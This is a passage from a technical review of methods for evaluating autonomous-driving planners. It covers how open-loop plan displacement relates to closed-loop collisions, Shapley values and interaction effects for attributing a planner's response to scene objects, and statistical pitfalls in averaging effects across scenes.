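Average displacement perfectly predicts average extra collisions across the planners. Within each planner, however, edits that move the plan further cause fewer extra collisions, with a correlation of −1. Pooling all nine edits gives a correlation of 0.8, which looks like strong support for using displacement to rank objects, even though that ranking is backwards for every planner.

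Something similar could happen with real planners. A planner that plans longer trajectories has more room for its plan to move and also reaches more pedestrians. This difference alone could make average displacement and collisions rise together across planners, even if the edits that displace a given planner's trajectory most are not the ones that make it collide. Conversely, displacement might rank the objects correctly for each planner, while the planners differ so much in general unsteadiness that their average displacements are unrelated to safety.

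Planners can differ enough in instability to distort comparisons of their raw responses. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* compares two copies of TransFuser, one trained in CARLA and one on real data, on the same real images. Replacing the image with plain grey changed the output of the CARLA-trained copy 8.4 times as much, but that copy was also 9.5 times as unstable to begin with. Dividing each response by that copy's instability brought the two within 12% of each other. Judged by raw displacement alone, the CARLA-trained copy would have seemed to rely on its camera far more than the other.

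### Studies that come close

Yang and colleagues address the question more directly than the benchmark comparisons do, because one of their predictors comes from scene edits. They tested which measurement best predicts how often each of six planners keeps at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians on the NAVSIM Singapore scenes. The rank correlation with this target was 0.09 for the NAVSIM score, 0.43 for the nuScenes error, and 0.83 for specificity measured on the Boston frames. Specificity is high when removing a harmless pedestrian leaves the plan unchanged.

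An open-loop count of collisions with pedestrians, which needs no edits, did almost as well, at 0.81. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and say the edits mainly help explain why the planners rank as they do. The target is also open-loop, and the analysis compares planners.

Schreier and colleagues kept one planner, PlanT, and varied the object detector, so differences between planners don't distort the correlation of 0.77 they found between displacement and collisions. But each of their 16 data points averages a detector's errors over many scenes, so the result can't show whether a particular missed car that moved the plan a long way also led to a crash. Cho and colleagues counted collisions after changing GroundAct's references, but only in open loop.

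None of these studies compares the displacement an edit causes with the closed-loop effect of the same edit across many edits.

### Both measures on the same edits

To make that comparison, a researcher would choose one planner and several hundred simulated scenes, and pick one object in each scene. The objects should include urgent hazards, mild hazards and harmless objects, because a narrower range would lower the correlation, just as dropping the worst models does in a comparison of models.

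The open-loop half is the usual removal test with paired seeds, and it measures both plan displacement and loss of clearance. Repeating the test at several moments of the drive is useful because the planner may not respond to an object until the vehicle is close to it.

The closed-loop half needs more care. If the object disappears from the simulated world, the vehicle can't hit it, and the collision rate may fall because the planner was bad at avoiding it. To test whether the planner's response protects anyone, the object has to stay in the world and disappear only from the planner's input. A simulator can do this by drawing the camera images without the object while still checking for collisions with it. This amounts to driving the blind plan, with a new blind plan at every step. For scene $s$ and $K$ random seeds, the effect is

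$$h_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Y^{\text{hidden}}_{s,k} - Y_{s,k}\right)$$

where $Y$ is the collision indicator or the impact speed. The result is the rank correlation between $h_s$ and the open-loop displacement $d_s$ over all scenes. The researcher can calculate it again for the loss of clearance or any other open-loop measure without driving the scenes again, and then repeat the experiment with another planner and report that planner's figure separately.

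With few seeds, noise in the closed-loop effect makes its correlation with an open-loop measure look weaker than it is. Suppose the true effects vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.3 in collision probability, and the vehicle collides in about a fifth of runs. Even a perfect linear relationship would then appear as a correlation of about 0.76 with 5 seeds for each version of a scene, and about 0.92 with 20. The researcher can estimate this noise from the same runs that give $h_s$ and correct for it.

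With 300 scenes, 20 seeds and two versions of each scene, the experiment takes 12,000 short drives per planner. A measured correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.58, compared with −0.3 to 0.9 with only eight data points.

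## Interactions between objects and Shapley values

Hiding one object per scene measures its effect while all the others stay visible. If two objects require the same response, each can mask the other's effect, as car A masks the effect of car B in the invented example scene.

The outcome here is the reduction in planned distance. For any set of objects $S$, let $v(S)$ be the 50 m that the planner covers on an empty road minus the distance it covers when it sees only the objects in $S$.

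| Test | A | B | C (billboard) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the object from the full scene | 6 m | 0 m | 0 m | 6 m |
| Add the object to an empty road | 35 m | 29 m | 4 m | 68 m |

Together the three objects shorten the plan by 35 m, but neither row adds up to that. The leave-one-out effects in the first row add up to less because B still causes braking when A is removed. The second row adds up to more because it counts much of the same braking for both A and B.

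### Interaction effects

The interaction effect of two objects is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't add up to. For objects $i$ and $j$, with the objects in $S$ also present, it is

$$I_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

For A and B with the billboard absent, this gives 35 − 35 − 29 + 0 = −29 m. The negative sign means that the two cars' effects overlap. B shortens the plan by 29 m on an empty road but by nothing when A is there. With the billboard present, the interaction is 35 − 35 − 29 + 4 = −25 m, because the billboard already shortens the plan by 4 m and B shortens it by only 25 m more. The size of an interaction therefore depends on what else is in the scene.

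Interactions can also be positive. Suppose a planner on a two-lane road covers 50 m when the road is empty and 48 m when it has to overtake a slow car. A vehicle alongside in the other lane has no effect by itself, but with both present, the planner can't overtake and covers only 30 m. The interaction is 20 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 18 m. Adding each vehicle alone to an empty road gives effects of 2 m and 0 m, which add up to far less than the joint effect of 20 m. Removing each from the full scene gives 20 m and 18 m, which add up to almost twice the joint effect.

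Removal thus understates the importance of objects that duplicate each other and overstates that of objects that work together, while addition does the reverse. This matters when researchers use removal to evaluate another method. *Importance is in your attention* (2022) ranks road users by a network's attention weights, removes them one at a time and finds that removing those with high weights tends to change the predicted ego trajectory most. A network that attends to two cars, either of which alone would make the ego vehicle stop, does badly on this test even though both cars matter.

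The same effect may explain part of the low accuracy that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found for attention on single-lane roads. If the planner is following a queue and a researcher removes the car directly ahead, the next car is probably moving at the same speed. The planned speed then hardly changes, and the removed car counts as irrelevant.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. In a driving scene, the players are the objects and the payoff is the outcome the researcher chose. The researcher adds the objects to the empty scene one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the outcome. An object's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of adding the objects.

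| Order of entry | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| A, C, B | 35 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| B, A, C | 6 m | 29 m | 0 m |
| B, C, A | 6 m | 29 m | 0 m |
| C, A, B | 31 m | 0 m | 4 m |
| C, B, A | 6 m | 25 m | 4 m |
| Average (Shapley value) | 19.83 m | 13.83 m | 1.33 m |

With $n$ objects in the set $N$, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

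The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the objects in $S$ enter before object $i$. For A, it is 1/3 when no other object has entered, 1/6 when only B has, 1/6 when only C has, and 1/3 when both have. A's value is therefore 35/3 + 6/6 + 31/6 + 6/3 = 19.83 m.

The three values add up to the joint effect of 35 m. This property, called efficiency, holds because each row of the table already divides the full 35 m. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasting, makes the same point about switching a model's inputs one at a time. Every order splits the total exactly, but the splits differ when the inputs interact. Averaging over the orders keeps the total and removes the dependence on any one order.

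*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026), which uses Shapley values inside a planner, lists two more properties. Players with identical roles get equal values, and a player that never changes the outcome gets zero. Car B has a leave-one-out effect of zero but a Shapley value of 13.83 m, because it changes the plan in scenes without A.

Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the objects involved. A's own effect is 35 m. Adding half of its −29 m interaction with B and half of its −4 m interaction with the billboard leaves 18.5 m. A also receives 1.33 m, a third of the +4 m three-way interaction, for a total of 19.83 m. The three-way interaction is positive because the pairwise interactions subtract the billboard's 4 m twice, once for each car.

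Interaction indices report the shared part separately. The Shapley interaction index averages $I_{ij}(S)$ over the sets of other objects, with equal total weight for each size of set. It is −27 m for A and B, the average of −29 and −25, and −2 m for each car paired with the billboard. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the single-object effects of 35, 29 and 4 m and assigns −27.67 m to the two cars and −2.67 m to each of the other pairs. These six numbers also add up to 35 m, and they show how much the cars' effects overlap, which the three Shapley values don't.

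### The cost of all subsets

Three objects have only eight subsets, so a researcher can run them all to calculate exact Shapley values. *AutoCF* (2026), a system for simulating floods, does this for three causes of flooding. Each extra object doubles the number of subsets. The scenes of Panda and colleagues had about 14 objects each, and 14 objects have 16,384 subsets. Autoware takes about 160 milliseconds to compute a plan, so running every subset for one such scene would take about 44 minutes, compared with 2.4 seconds for removing the objects one at a time.

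The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random. Each order requires one plan for the empty scene and one after each object is added, so $L$ orders over $n$ objects take $L(n+1)$ plans. With 14 objects and 128 orders, that is 1,920 plans, which take about 5 minutes.

The sampling error depends on how much an object's credit varies between orders. Car A's credit has a standard deviation of 13.9 m, so the standard error of its estimated value would be 4.4 m with 10 random orders and 1.2 m with 128. The values of A and B differ by 6 m, so their ranking from 10 orders could easily be wrong. The estimated values add up to exactly 35 m for any number of orders, so a correct total doesn't show that the sample was large enough.

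Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, tested this kind of sampling on small artificial tasks where they could also calculate the exact values. With 128 orders, the rank correlation between sampled and exact values was above 0.89 in all three tasks. They used the same random seed for every run within an order.

Noise can also give irrelevant objects nonzero Shapley values. Suppose a scene contains 14 irrelevant objects, and the outcome is the distance between the plan and the plan for an empty road. If random draws alone displace the plan by 0.9 m, the first object to enter gets credit for all 0.9 m. Averaged over all orders of entry, each object's value is about 6 cm.

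### One object on an empty road

In later work with Urbano Hidalgo, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez avoided the masking problem by starting from an empty road, as in the second row of the first table. They generated 10,000 traffic scenes at one T-junction, with 50 to 400 vehicles per square kilometre. The cars' relevance, measured by the average displacement of Autoware's plan, ranged from 0 to 10.4 m.

The design takes no more computation than removal, and each result depends only on the ego vehicle, the junction and one car. This let them train their small relevance model, which they also used to map relevance around the ego vehicle. Positions behind the ego vehicle had zero relevance at every speed they show. Higher speeds increased the relevance of positions ahead but didn't change which positions mattered.

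However, the results can't show how several cars together affect the planner. In the example scene, they would assign B 29 m, although the planner's response to A already includes all of that braking. On the two-lane road, they would assign zero to the vehicle alongside, although it stops the planner from overtaking. A system that skipped processing for "irrelevant" objects, one of the uses Lusvarghi and colleagues propose, might then ignore that vehicle and hit it while changing lanes.

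Other cars also influence the results indirectly. Lusvarghi and colleagues take each car's future path from the full traffic simulation and then give Autoware only that car. If the car braked because of another one in front of it, it still brakes in the test, so part of the front car's influence is counted as relevance of the car behind.

Lusvarghi and colleagues describe the two cars at their T-junction as confounding each other's relevance. A confounder is normally a common cause that makes two things look related when neither affects the other. This problem doesn't arise when a researcher sets every input of the planner directly. The two cars are redundant causes, and the interaction effect measures their redundancy. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave the objects' influence on one another's relevance and the link to safety measures for future work.

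### Early results on forecasting models

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied Shapley values to models that forecast how a pedestrian, vehicle or sports player will move. They computed a Shapley value for the target's own past path and for each of its neighbours, with the forecast's error against the target's actual path as the payoff. To drop a neighbour, they cut its link to the target inside the network, which has the same effect as removing it from the scene. To drop the past path, they replaced it with a stationary one.

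Because the neighbours change from scene to scene, they defined a social interaction score as the largest value among the neighbours in each scene, averaged over the data set. They also added a random person or vehicle from elsewhere to see how much credit an irrelevant neighbour would get.

On two pedestrian data sets and on nuScenes, the score was close to zero, and the random neighbour got almost the same credit as the real ones. Removing all neighbours did not change the average error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes, which stayed at 0.49 m. On recordings of professional basketball, removing them raised the model's error by 36%, and raised the error of a version with separate links to each neighbour by 57%. The models could therefore learn interactions when doing so improved their predictions on the data.

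Makansi and colleagues caution that a small Shapley value doesn't show that one road user has no influence on another, because the model may have failed to learn that influence. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their results are mainly useful as history.

### Helpful and harmful road users

*Super Agents and Confounders* (April 2026) repeats the analysis with newer forecasting models. The payoff is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded path, which is low when the model gave that path a high probability. The researchers estimated Shapley values from random orders of the road users. They called a road user a Super Agent if, on average, adding it lowered the negative log-likelihood, and a Confounding Agent if adding it had the opposite effect.

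They then ran an insertion test. They started with a scene that had no other road users, added road users in order from the most helpful to the most harmful, and recorded the error at each step. For QEANet, a model trained on nuScenes, the error fell over the first few additions and then rose again as the harmful road users were added. The table gives the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest predicted one at three points in this test.

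| Model | Data | No other road users | Only Super Agents | All road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop | Waymo, two targets at once | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

On nuScenes, harmful road users cancelled about 60% of the benefit of helpful ones for QEANet and 46% for LAformer. The researchers conclude that good and bad influences nearly cancel each other out, but this result comes from the two nuScenes models. Harmful road users cancelled only about 3% of the benefit for MTR and EDA, and about a quarter for BeTop.

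Some of the gap would appear even without harmful influences. The researchers used the recorded path to decide which road users helped, then measured the error against the same path. If every road user's contribution were random, keeping only those that happened to help would still lower the error. The researchers state that finding the Super Agents requires the true future, so a car couldn't use the method while driving.

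For one trained QEANet, the Shapley values mostly agreed on which agents were helpful across five sets of random draws, so they aren't just sampling noise. But across five networks with the same design and data but different training seeds, the labels matched only about as often as random labels would. A Shapley value from one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to the scene or to the next version of the same model.

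They also compared MTR's values with the human labels of Roelofs and colleagues. Road users that annotators had marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to help the forecast, and the others helped at chance level. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't prioritise the causal ones. However, their own removal test suggests the opposite, because deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 61.7% on average, compared with 12.7% for the non-causal ones. For EDA, the figures were 72.7% and 17.0%.

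The two results are compatible if the causal road users strongly influence the forecast but often move it away from the recorded path. The sign of a Shapley value shows only whether the forecast got closer to what one driver did.

### Choosing the outcome

When the subject is a planner, the outcome measured also determines which objects get credit. Suppose all three objects stay on the road in the example scene and the planner sees only some of them. The next table divides credit for three outcomes among the objects. The impact speeds assume even braking, as before.

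| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in planned distance | 19.83 m | 13.83 m | 1.33 m | 35 m |
| Collision avoided (1 if yes) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in impact speed | 5.98 m/s | 3.80 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 10 m/s |

B gets no credit for avoiding the collision, because a planner that sees B but not A still runs into A. B gets more than a third of the credit for reducing the impact speed, because a planner that brakes for B hits A at a much lower speed.

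With plan displacement as the payoff, objects that affect the plan can get zero credit. Suppose a cyclist on the left would alone push the plan 0.5 m to the right, and a parked van on the right would alone push it 0.5 m to the left. With both present, the planner drives down the middle, as on an empty road. The joint displacement is zero, and the two objects get equal credits that add up to it, so each credit is zero. Using the signed sideways position as the payoff instead gives credits of +0.5 m and −0.5 m.

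The dependence on the outcome is a limited drawback because planning takes most of the computing time. Once a researcher has stored the plan for each subset, calculating other outcomes from it takes little extra time. Comparing outcomes is also useful. B's large credit for displacement and zero credit for collisions show that the planner responds to B, but that seeing B can't replace seeing A for avoiding collisions.

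### Subsets that never occur

The Shapley formula gives equal total weight to each possible number of other objects present. In a scene with 14 objects, the cases with at most two others present get 3/14 of the weight, or about a fifth. If the planner trained in dense traffic, it may behave oddly in these nearly empty scenes, as Roelofs and colleagues suspected of their forecasters. Edited images have a further problem, because emptying a busy street means repainting much of the picture.

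*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives an example in which Shapley values depend heavily on such cases. A self-driving car reads a road sign that gives a direction and a distance, and turns right. Agent A follows the direction if it is visible and otherwise turns at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and otherwise turns at random. The two behave identically when the whole sign is visible. Seeing the whole sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. The Shapley formula attributes all of that increase to the direction for agent A, but splits it equally between the direction and the distance for agent B.

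A planner can run on the reduced scene, so the researcher doesn't have to assume what happens when something is missing. An empty road is also a normal input for a planner that takes a list of objects. For other inputs, the researcher can check whether the result depends on what replaces the removed part. Kim and Park blanked a robot's inputs in four ways, including average images and blur, and the resulting rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. They recommend relying more on the rankings than on the sizes of the values.

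Grouping objects avoids some of the strangest subsets and reduces computation. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* merges vehicles that are close together or behave alike into a single unit. In the example scene, treating A and B as one queue gives the queue a Shapley value of 33 m and raises the billboard's from 1.33 m to 2 m, even though the planner and the scene are unchanged. The result therefore depends on how the researcher groups the objects.

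Even when every subset is realistic, an object's Shapley value may not match its effect in any of them. B's value is 13.83 m, but adding B changes the plan by 0 m, 25 m or 29 m, depending on which objects are already there. Shapley values are useful for dividing a total among objects, but the effect of a particular failure has to be measured directly. For example, if the detector misses both cars, the plan lengthens by 31 m, and a single run with only the billboard visible gives this number.

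### Credit and danger

Like plan displacement, Shapley values measure how much the planner responds to an object, which can differ from how much danger the object poses or faces. A pedestrian whom the planner overlooks gets no credit in any subset, even if the car is about to hit them.

*Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (2023) handles part of this problem with extra interventions. It removes each vehicle and checks whether the ego vehicle's trajectory changes. It also simulates the vehicle braking hard and tests whether it would become a danger, so a car that has no influence now can still count as important. Finally, it changes the ego vehicle's own speed and checks for collisions.

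*CARGO* (2026), which studies cooperative driving by several vehicles, distinguishes an agent's causal contribution from its causal responsibility. Contribution is how much the agent helps or hinders the useful actions of others, and responsibility is the risk it created that a safer action would have avoided. The distinction would also help in testing a planner, because measuring responsibility requires a comparison with a better plan, while attribution over objects compares only the planner's own plans.

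### Shapley values for collisions

The closest work on a safety outcome in driving is *Who is Responsible?* by Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), which divides the blame for a crash among road users. Each road user is a player, and it joins a coalition by replacing its actual move with the safest one available. The payoff is the probability of a collision, and each road user's share of the blame is called its degree of responsibility. They used the CARLA simulator to recreate three types of crash from a US road-safety agency's catalogue.

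In the first crash, a car hits a standing pedestrian while another car drives alongside, and the car that hits the pedestrian gets the full share. In the second, a car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, and each gets 0.5, while a third vehicle gets zero. In the third, a car pulls out of a petrol station into a truck's lane and gets the full share.

Niu and colleagues explain the second result in two incompatible ways. They say that the car and the motorcycle would have had to cooperate to avoid the crash, and also that either could have avoided it alone. The Shapley values are 0.5 each in both cases, so they can't distinguish the two explanations, but the interaction effect can. With "crash avoided" as the outcome, the interaction effect is −1 if either one's safe action is enough and +1 if both are needed. This matters in practice because correcting one driver prevents the crash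 only in the first case.

Niu and colleagues took the original movements from the simulator but calculated the alternatives in a simplified model, which divides the road into 8 to 12 cells and assumes that every vehicle always moves to the cell it intends to. The players in the Shapley calculation are also the road users' own actions, so the results don't show which objects a planner relies on.

Kim and Park did rerun the whole task for every subset, but with a simulated robot arm. Their players are blocks of input, such as the wrist camera during one stage of the task, and the payoff is whether the arm completes the task. They ran OpenVLA-OFT, a published robot controller, on 30 tasks and compared several ways of ranking the blocks. A ranking's deletion score is high if replacing its top blocks makes the task fail, and its insertion score is high if keeping only those blocks makes the task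 succeed.

| Ranking method | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value on task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Leave-one-out on task success | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the arm's action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The immediate change in the robot's action, which corresponds to open-loop plan displacement in driving, predicted failures less well than Shapley values did. On deletion, leave-one-out and Shapley values scored within the margin of error of each other. Leave-one-out scored much lower on insertion, as expected if it missed inputs that duplicate each other, although all the insertion scores were low.

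Kim and Park also measured interactions between earlier and later inputs, about 31% of which were negative. In these pairs, the later input raised the success rate by an average of 0.025 when the earlier one was intact and 0.082 when it was replaced. A leave-one-out test would measure only the smaller effect. The experiment covers one controller, and each task's stages come from a single successful run, so the figures may not carry over to other robots, let alone cars.

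Other simulation studies use Shapley values to divide rewards. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) reruns episodes to divide the total reward among moments in time. *Stable and Efficient Shapley Value-Based Reward Reallocation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses Shapley values in CARLA to share the training reward among cooperating vehicles. No published study appears to divide a planner's closed-loop collisions among the objects it sees.

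Such a study would extend the hidden-object experiment from one object to several. With three objects per scene, the researcher would drive eight versions of each scene. All the objects would stay on the road in every version, but the planner would see a different subset of them each time. With 300 scenes and 20 seeds, that makes 48,000 short drives per planner, four times as many as with one object. Sampling 128 orderings of 14 objects would take 1,920 drives for a single scene, even with one drive per subset.

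The researcher would therefore have to pick the three objects beforehand, using open-loop tests that take less compute. Removal alone would discard car B, and addition alone would discard the vehicle that blocks the overtaking lane. The researcher could run both tests and keep any object that changes the plan in either one, which takes about $2n$ plans for $n$ objects. This can still miss a vehicle that affects the plan only when a second vehicle is present, if two other vehicles have the same effect. Finding those cases would require testing pairs as well.

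## Averaging effects over many scenes

Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values describe a planner's response in one scene. Researchers average them over hundreds of scenes to describe the planner's general behavior. The average can be large just because a planner is noisy, and it can be close to zero even if the planner reacts strongly in the few scenes where a reaction matters.

For scene $s$, let $\Delta_s$ be the outcome when the object is in the planner's input minus the outcome when it isn't. The average effect is the mean of $\Delta_s$ over all scenes. If the outcome is clearance, a positive value means the planner leaves more room when the object is in its input. Plan displacement can replace $\Delta_s$, but it has no sign.

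### Signed and unsigned effects

Random draws alone can give an object with no effect an average displacement of 0.9 m, as in the earlier calculation, and averaging over more scenes doesn't reduce it. Signed outcomes such as planned distance and clearance don't have this bias. If random draws change the planned distance with a standard deviation of 1.15 m per scene, the average change over 1,000 independent scenes will usually be within about 7 cm of zero for an object with no effect.

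Real effects can cancel in the same way. A planner that stops 4 m earlier for half of the pedestrians and drives 4 m further for the other half has an average signed effect of zero, although it responds to all of them. Reporting the share of scenes with a change in each direction avoids this problem. Pooling planners can also hide effects. In the check-up by Yang and colleagues, clearance increased about as often as it decreased across the pooled planners, which hid SimLingo's tendency to move towards the pedestrian (median change of −0.59 m).

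A researcher who needs an unsigned measure can subtract the noise from squared displacements. Let $d$ be the displacement after the edit and $d_0$ the displacement between two runs on the unedited scene, with different seeds in both cases. If the noise is unrelated to the effect, the average of $d^2$ minus the average of $d_0^2$ estimates the average squared effect. With 1 m of noise and a true effect of 1 m, the averages are 2 m² and 1 m², and the square root of their difference is the correct 1 m. Subtracting the plain distances, as in the paraphrase control, would understate the effect.

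### Scenes that need a reaction

Most recorded frames contain nothing the vehicle has to avoid. At the recorded speeds, the blind plan came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 53 of Yang and colleagues' 1,476 planner-scene combinations, or 3.6%. A planner that gained a metre of clearance in each of those cases and none in the others would gain less than 4 cm on average.

The average that matters for safety covers only the set $N$ of scenes in which the blind plan is unsafe:

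$$\bar\Delta_N = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{s\in N}\Delta_s$$

Defining $N$ by the blind plan is important. Selecting the scenes in which the original plan is unsafe would exclude every scene where the planner saw the pedestrian and stopped in time, leaving only the failures.

Choosing scenes by the blind plan also introduces a bias when the planner is random. Suppose a planner ignores pedestrians and, by chance, half its plans reach them. Among the scenes where the blind plan reaches the pedestrian, a separately drawn original plan stops short half the time, so the planner appears to avoid half the collisions. Using the same seed for both plans reduces this bias, and Yang and colleagues fixed the seed for DiffusionDrive. Another remedy is to choose the scenes with one set of blind plans and measure the effect against another set. The bias makes avoidance look more common, so it can't explain the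 low rate of 1.9% in the check-up.

The set $N$ also differs between planners, so their conditional averages cover different scenes. With the imposed speeds included, 11% to 30% of cases needed a reaction, depending on the planner, because longer planned trajectories reach more pedestrians. To compare planners on the same scenes, a researcher can choose those in which a vehicle that kept its speed and direction would come too close. Some of these scenes won't test a given planner, for instance because the planner was going to turn off anyway.

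Benchmark scores can also hide how models perform in the important scenes. Yang and colleagues calculated NAVSIM's extended score, EPDMS, for all 783 Singapore scenes and for the 246 with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path. AutoVLA ranked first on the full set (0.683) and fifth on the pedestrian scenes (0.414), while DiffusionDrive rose from fourth (0.535) to second (0.775). The rank correlation between the two sets was −0.09. They attribute 95% of the spread in the full-set score to rules on staying within the map, which have little to do with pedestrians.

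### Medians, tail shares and ratios

A few large effects can dominate a mean. In Panda and colleagues' data, one fire hydrant moved the plan by 2.04 m and accounted for 22% of the total displacement across all 17 hydrants. Without it, the mean for hydrants falls from 0.54 m, which is above the mean for people, to 0.45 m, which is just below it.

Such outliers barely affect the median, but it misses any effect that appears in fewer than half the scenes. If a planner brakes correctly for one pedestrian in ten and does not react to the others, its median effect is zero. The tail share, the proportion of scenes with an effect above some threshold, counts the scenes where the planner brakes. In the check-up, the median clearance change describes the typical case, and the rate of genuine avoidance is a tail share.

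Tail shares depend on the threshold. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found that plans failed NAVSIM's comfort limits in only 0.14% of evaluations. A planner's motion can become much rougher without changing that share, so they also measured the motion directly. Reporting the share at two or three thresholds, along with the mean and median, would show whether a result for scene edits depends on a single threshold.

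Comparing two effects as a ratio requires choosing whether to average the ratios or divide the averages. Suppose removing the pedestrian moves the plan 0.1 m in one scene and 0.5 m in another, and darkening the image moves it 0.01 m and 2 m. The ratios are 10 and 0.25, and their mean of about 5.1 suggests that the pedestrian matters much more than the lighting. Dividing the average removal effect by the average lighting effect gives 0.3, which suggests the opposite. Yang and colleagues use this ratio of means. It is more stable because a scene with almost no lighting effect can't inflate it, but scenes with large lighting effects influence it most. They also report the share of scenes in which removing the pedestrian moved the plan further than darkening did, which was 4% to 23% depending on the planner. This share avoids dividing by small numbers and supports the same conclusion as their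 ratio of means.

Averages of percentages also depend on how often each planner appears. Manalu and colleagues report that, across AutoVLA and ORION, deleting a model's text or replacing it with filler had on average 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That figure matches a plain average over their results table, where AutoVLA appears on two data sets and ORION on one. Weighting the two models equally gives about 13.7%, the average of about 19.6% for AutoVLA and 7.7% for ORION. The table gives no uncertainty intervals, so readers can't judge which of the smaller effects differ from zero.

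### The largest effect in each scene

Studies often pick the object with the largest effect in each scene and average over those objects. This average is biased upwards, because the largest of several noisy measurements is usually one that chance has increased. Suppose a scene has 14 objects with the same true effect, and their measured displacements follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.4 m, so many are small and a few are large. The largest of the 14 will be about 1.3 m on average.

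The bias grows with the number of objects, which ranged from 6 to 32 per scene in Panda and colleagues' data. Under the same assumptions, the largest displacement averages 2.45 times the mean in a scene with 6 objects and about 4.1 times with 32. They found only a weak correlation (0.11) between the number of objects and the largest displacement, so other differences between scenes must matter more. But their ranking of objects changed between seeds, so chance helped decide which object came first. They could remove the bias by choosing the top object from two of their three runs and measuring its displacement on the third.

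Guo and colleagues' audit of SparseDrive has a related problem. They found that 150 flagged objects had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for 64 objects that could physically affect the vehicle, and called this a direct sign of causal confusion inside the planner. But their method flags an object only if its influence is more than half the largest in the frame, and they didn't apply this requirement to the physically relevant objects. A fair comparison would apply it to both groups.

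### Which frames enter the average

An average effect applies to the frames the researcher chose, and selection rules differ widely. Panda and colleagues took the frame with the most detected objects from each recording, so their results describe crowded moments. Pooling all the object removals also gives a scene with 32 objects more than five times the weight of a scene with 6. Averaging within each scene first would give every scene equal weight.

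*SparseWAM* (2026) selects frames to suit each edit. Using daytime images from NAVSIM, it removes the car ahead from frames in which the vehicle is following one, and inserts a pedestrian into frames of open road. Each type of edit has 400 pairs, and two people checked every edited image. The average effect of removing the car ahead therefore covers only scenes with a car to follow, which makes it easier to interpret than an average over all driving.

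*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) used a vision-language model to propose edits, and the model found a suitable one for 615 of 1,000 scenes. The main analysis covers 479 edits of four kinds, including 193 that turned a green light red and 145 that added a pedestrian. A single average over all 479 would mostly reflect those two kinds, so a separate average for each kind is more informative.

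If the model under test helps to choose the frames, different models are tested on different scenes. Manalu and colleagues removed the object named in each model's text, which gave 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. A difference between the models' average effects could come from differences in the objects removed.

Excluding failed edits also changes the average. For planners that use several cameras, Yang and colleagues kept only the frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian, but some removals still left a detectable pedestrian. When they kept only the edits that the detection program confirmed, the lighting ratio rose from 0.23–0.47 to 0.30–0.64. The failed edits had made the pedestrian's effect look smaller, though darkening still moved every plan further than removing the pedestrian did. Roelofs and colleagues found that forecasting models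 were more sensitive to deleted road users when the recorded vehicle was moving faster, so a sample in which the recorded vehicle is often stationary will have a smaller average effect.

### Frames from the same drive

Successive frames of a recording show almost the same street, road users and speed, so the effects of an edit on them are similar. Suppose a researcher takes $m$ frames from each scene, and the effects in any two frames of the same scene have a correlation of $\rho$. If each effect has variance $\sigma^2$, the average over the scene has a variance of

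$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The term in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent frames. With 20 frames per scene and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 1,000 frames from 50 scenes give an average about as precise as 95 independent frames would. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1 m, the standard error of the average is about 10 cm instead of the 3 cm that a formula for independent frames would give, which makes the correct 95% interval more than three times as wide.

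Adding frames from the same scenes hardly helps. When frames from the same scene have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than two independent frames, so 50 scenes provide at most as much as 100 independent frames. Recording 50 new scenes would double the information.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the 6,019 frames of the nuScenes validation set come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and that frames within a scene are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be fewer than 300 independent frames. The real correlation depends on the planner, the edit and the outcome, and a researcher can estimate it by comparing how much the effects vary within scenes and between them.

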